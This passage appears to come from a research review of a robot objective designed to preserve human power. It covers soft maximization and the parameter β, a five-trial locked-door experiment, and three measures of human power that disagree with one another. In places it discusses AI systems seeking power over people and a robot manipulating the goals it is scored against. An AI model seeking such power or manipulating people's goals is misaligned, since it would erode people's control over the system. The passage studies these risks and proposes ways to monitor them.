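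Their result shows that replacing maximization with a soft rule is not enough to remove the tendency to seek power. It does not prove that a robot with Heitzig and Potham's objective would seek power at people's expense, because it describes what happens under most settings, whereas this robot has one objective, which its designers chose in order to protect people.

### What the experiments tested

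The only experiment with the robot itself is Heitzig and Potham's 2025 locked-door test. The robot succeeded in all five trials, which is encouraging, but at the 95% confidence level this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

The main text gives the starting value of β as 1, but a table in the supplement gives 0.1. The difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, but it probably doesn't affect the final behaviour.

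The experiment did not compare different final values of β or use a deliberately flawed metric, so it shows that a robot trained with this rule can be useful on a simple task, but not that softness made it safer. A direct test would leave something important out of the metric, train robots at several values of β and compare how much real power the person had under each. The experiment also did not include buttons that could disable the robot, a second person to mislead or resources to divide.

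Heitzig and Potham do not appear to have published their planned companion paper yet. Newer simulations concern the measure of individual power, not the robot's behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares that measure with the older, information-based measure of empowerment and with goal revelation. Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens.

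Individual power provably sets a lower limit on goal revelation, and empowerment sets an upper limit. But high goal revelation or empowerment does not guarantee that people can attain their goals. For example, if someone rewires a person's control panel so that every button produces the wrong result, the person can no longer attain anything. Goal revelation stays the same, because an observer can still work out what the person wanted.

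In simulated random environments with a single step, the three measures agreed on the best state only about half the time, even though the environments excluded the two known ways in which the measures diverge. The choice of measure can therefore change which state a robot aims for, whatever its β. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself, and they mention a separate manuscript on how a robot that pursues goal attainment could manipulate the list of goals.

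They also propose monitoring how much power people retain once a system is in use, by comparing how often people satisfy the goals they pursue with how often those goals would be satisfied by chance. Both rates can be estimated from records of people's interactions with the system. Designers could use this comparison to check whether changing β helps or harms people in practice, but only for the goals they think to include.
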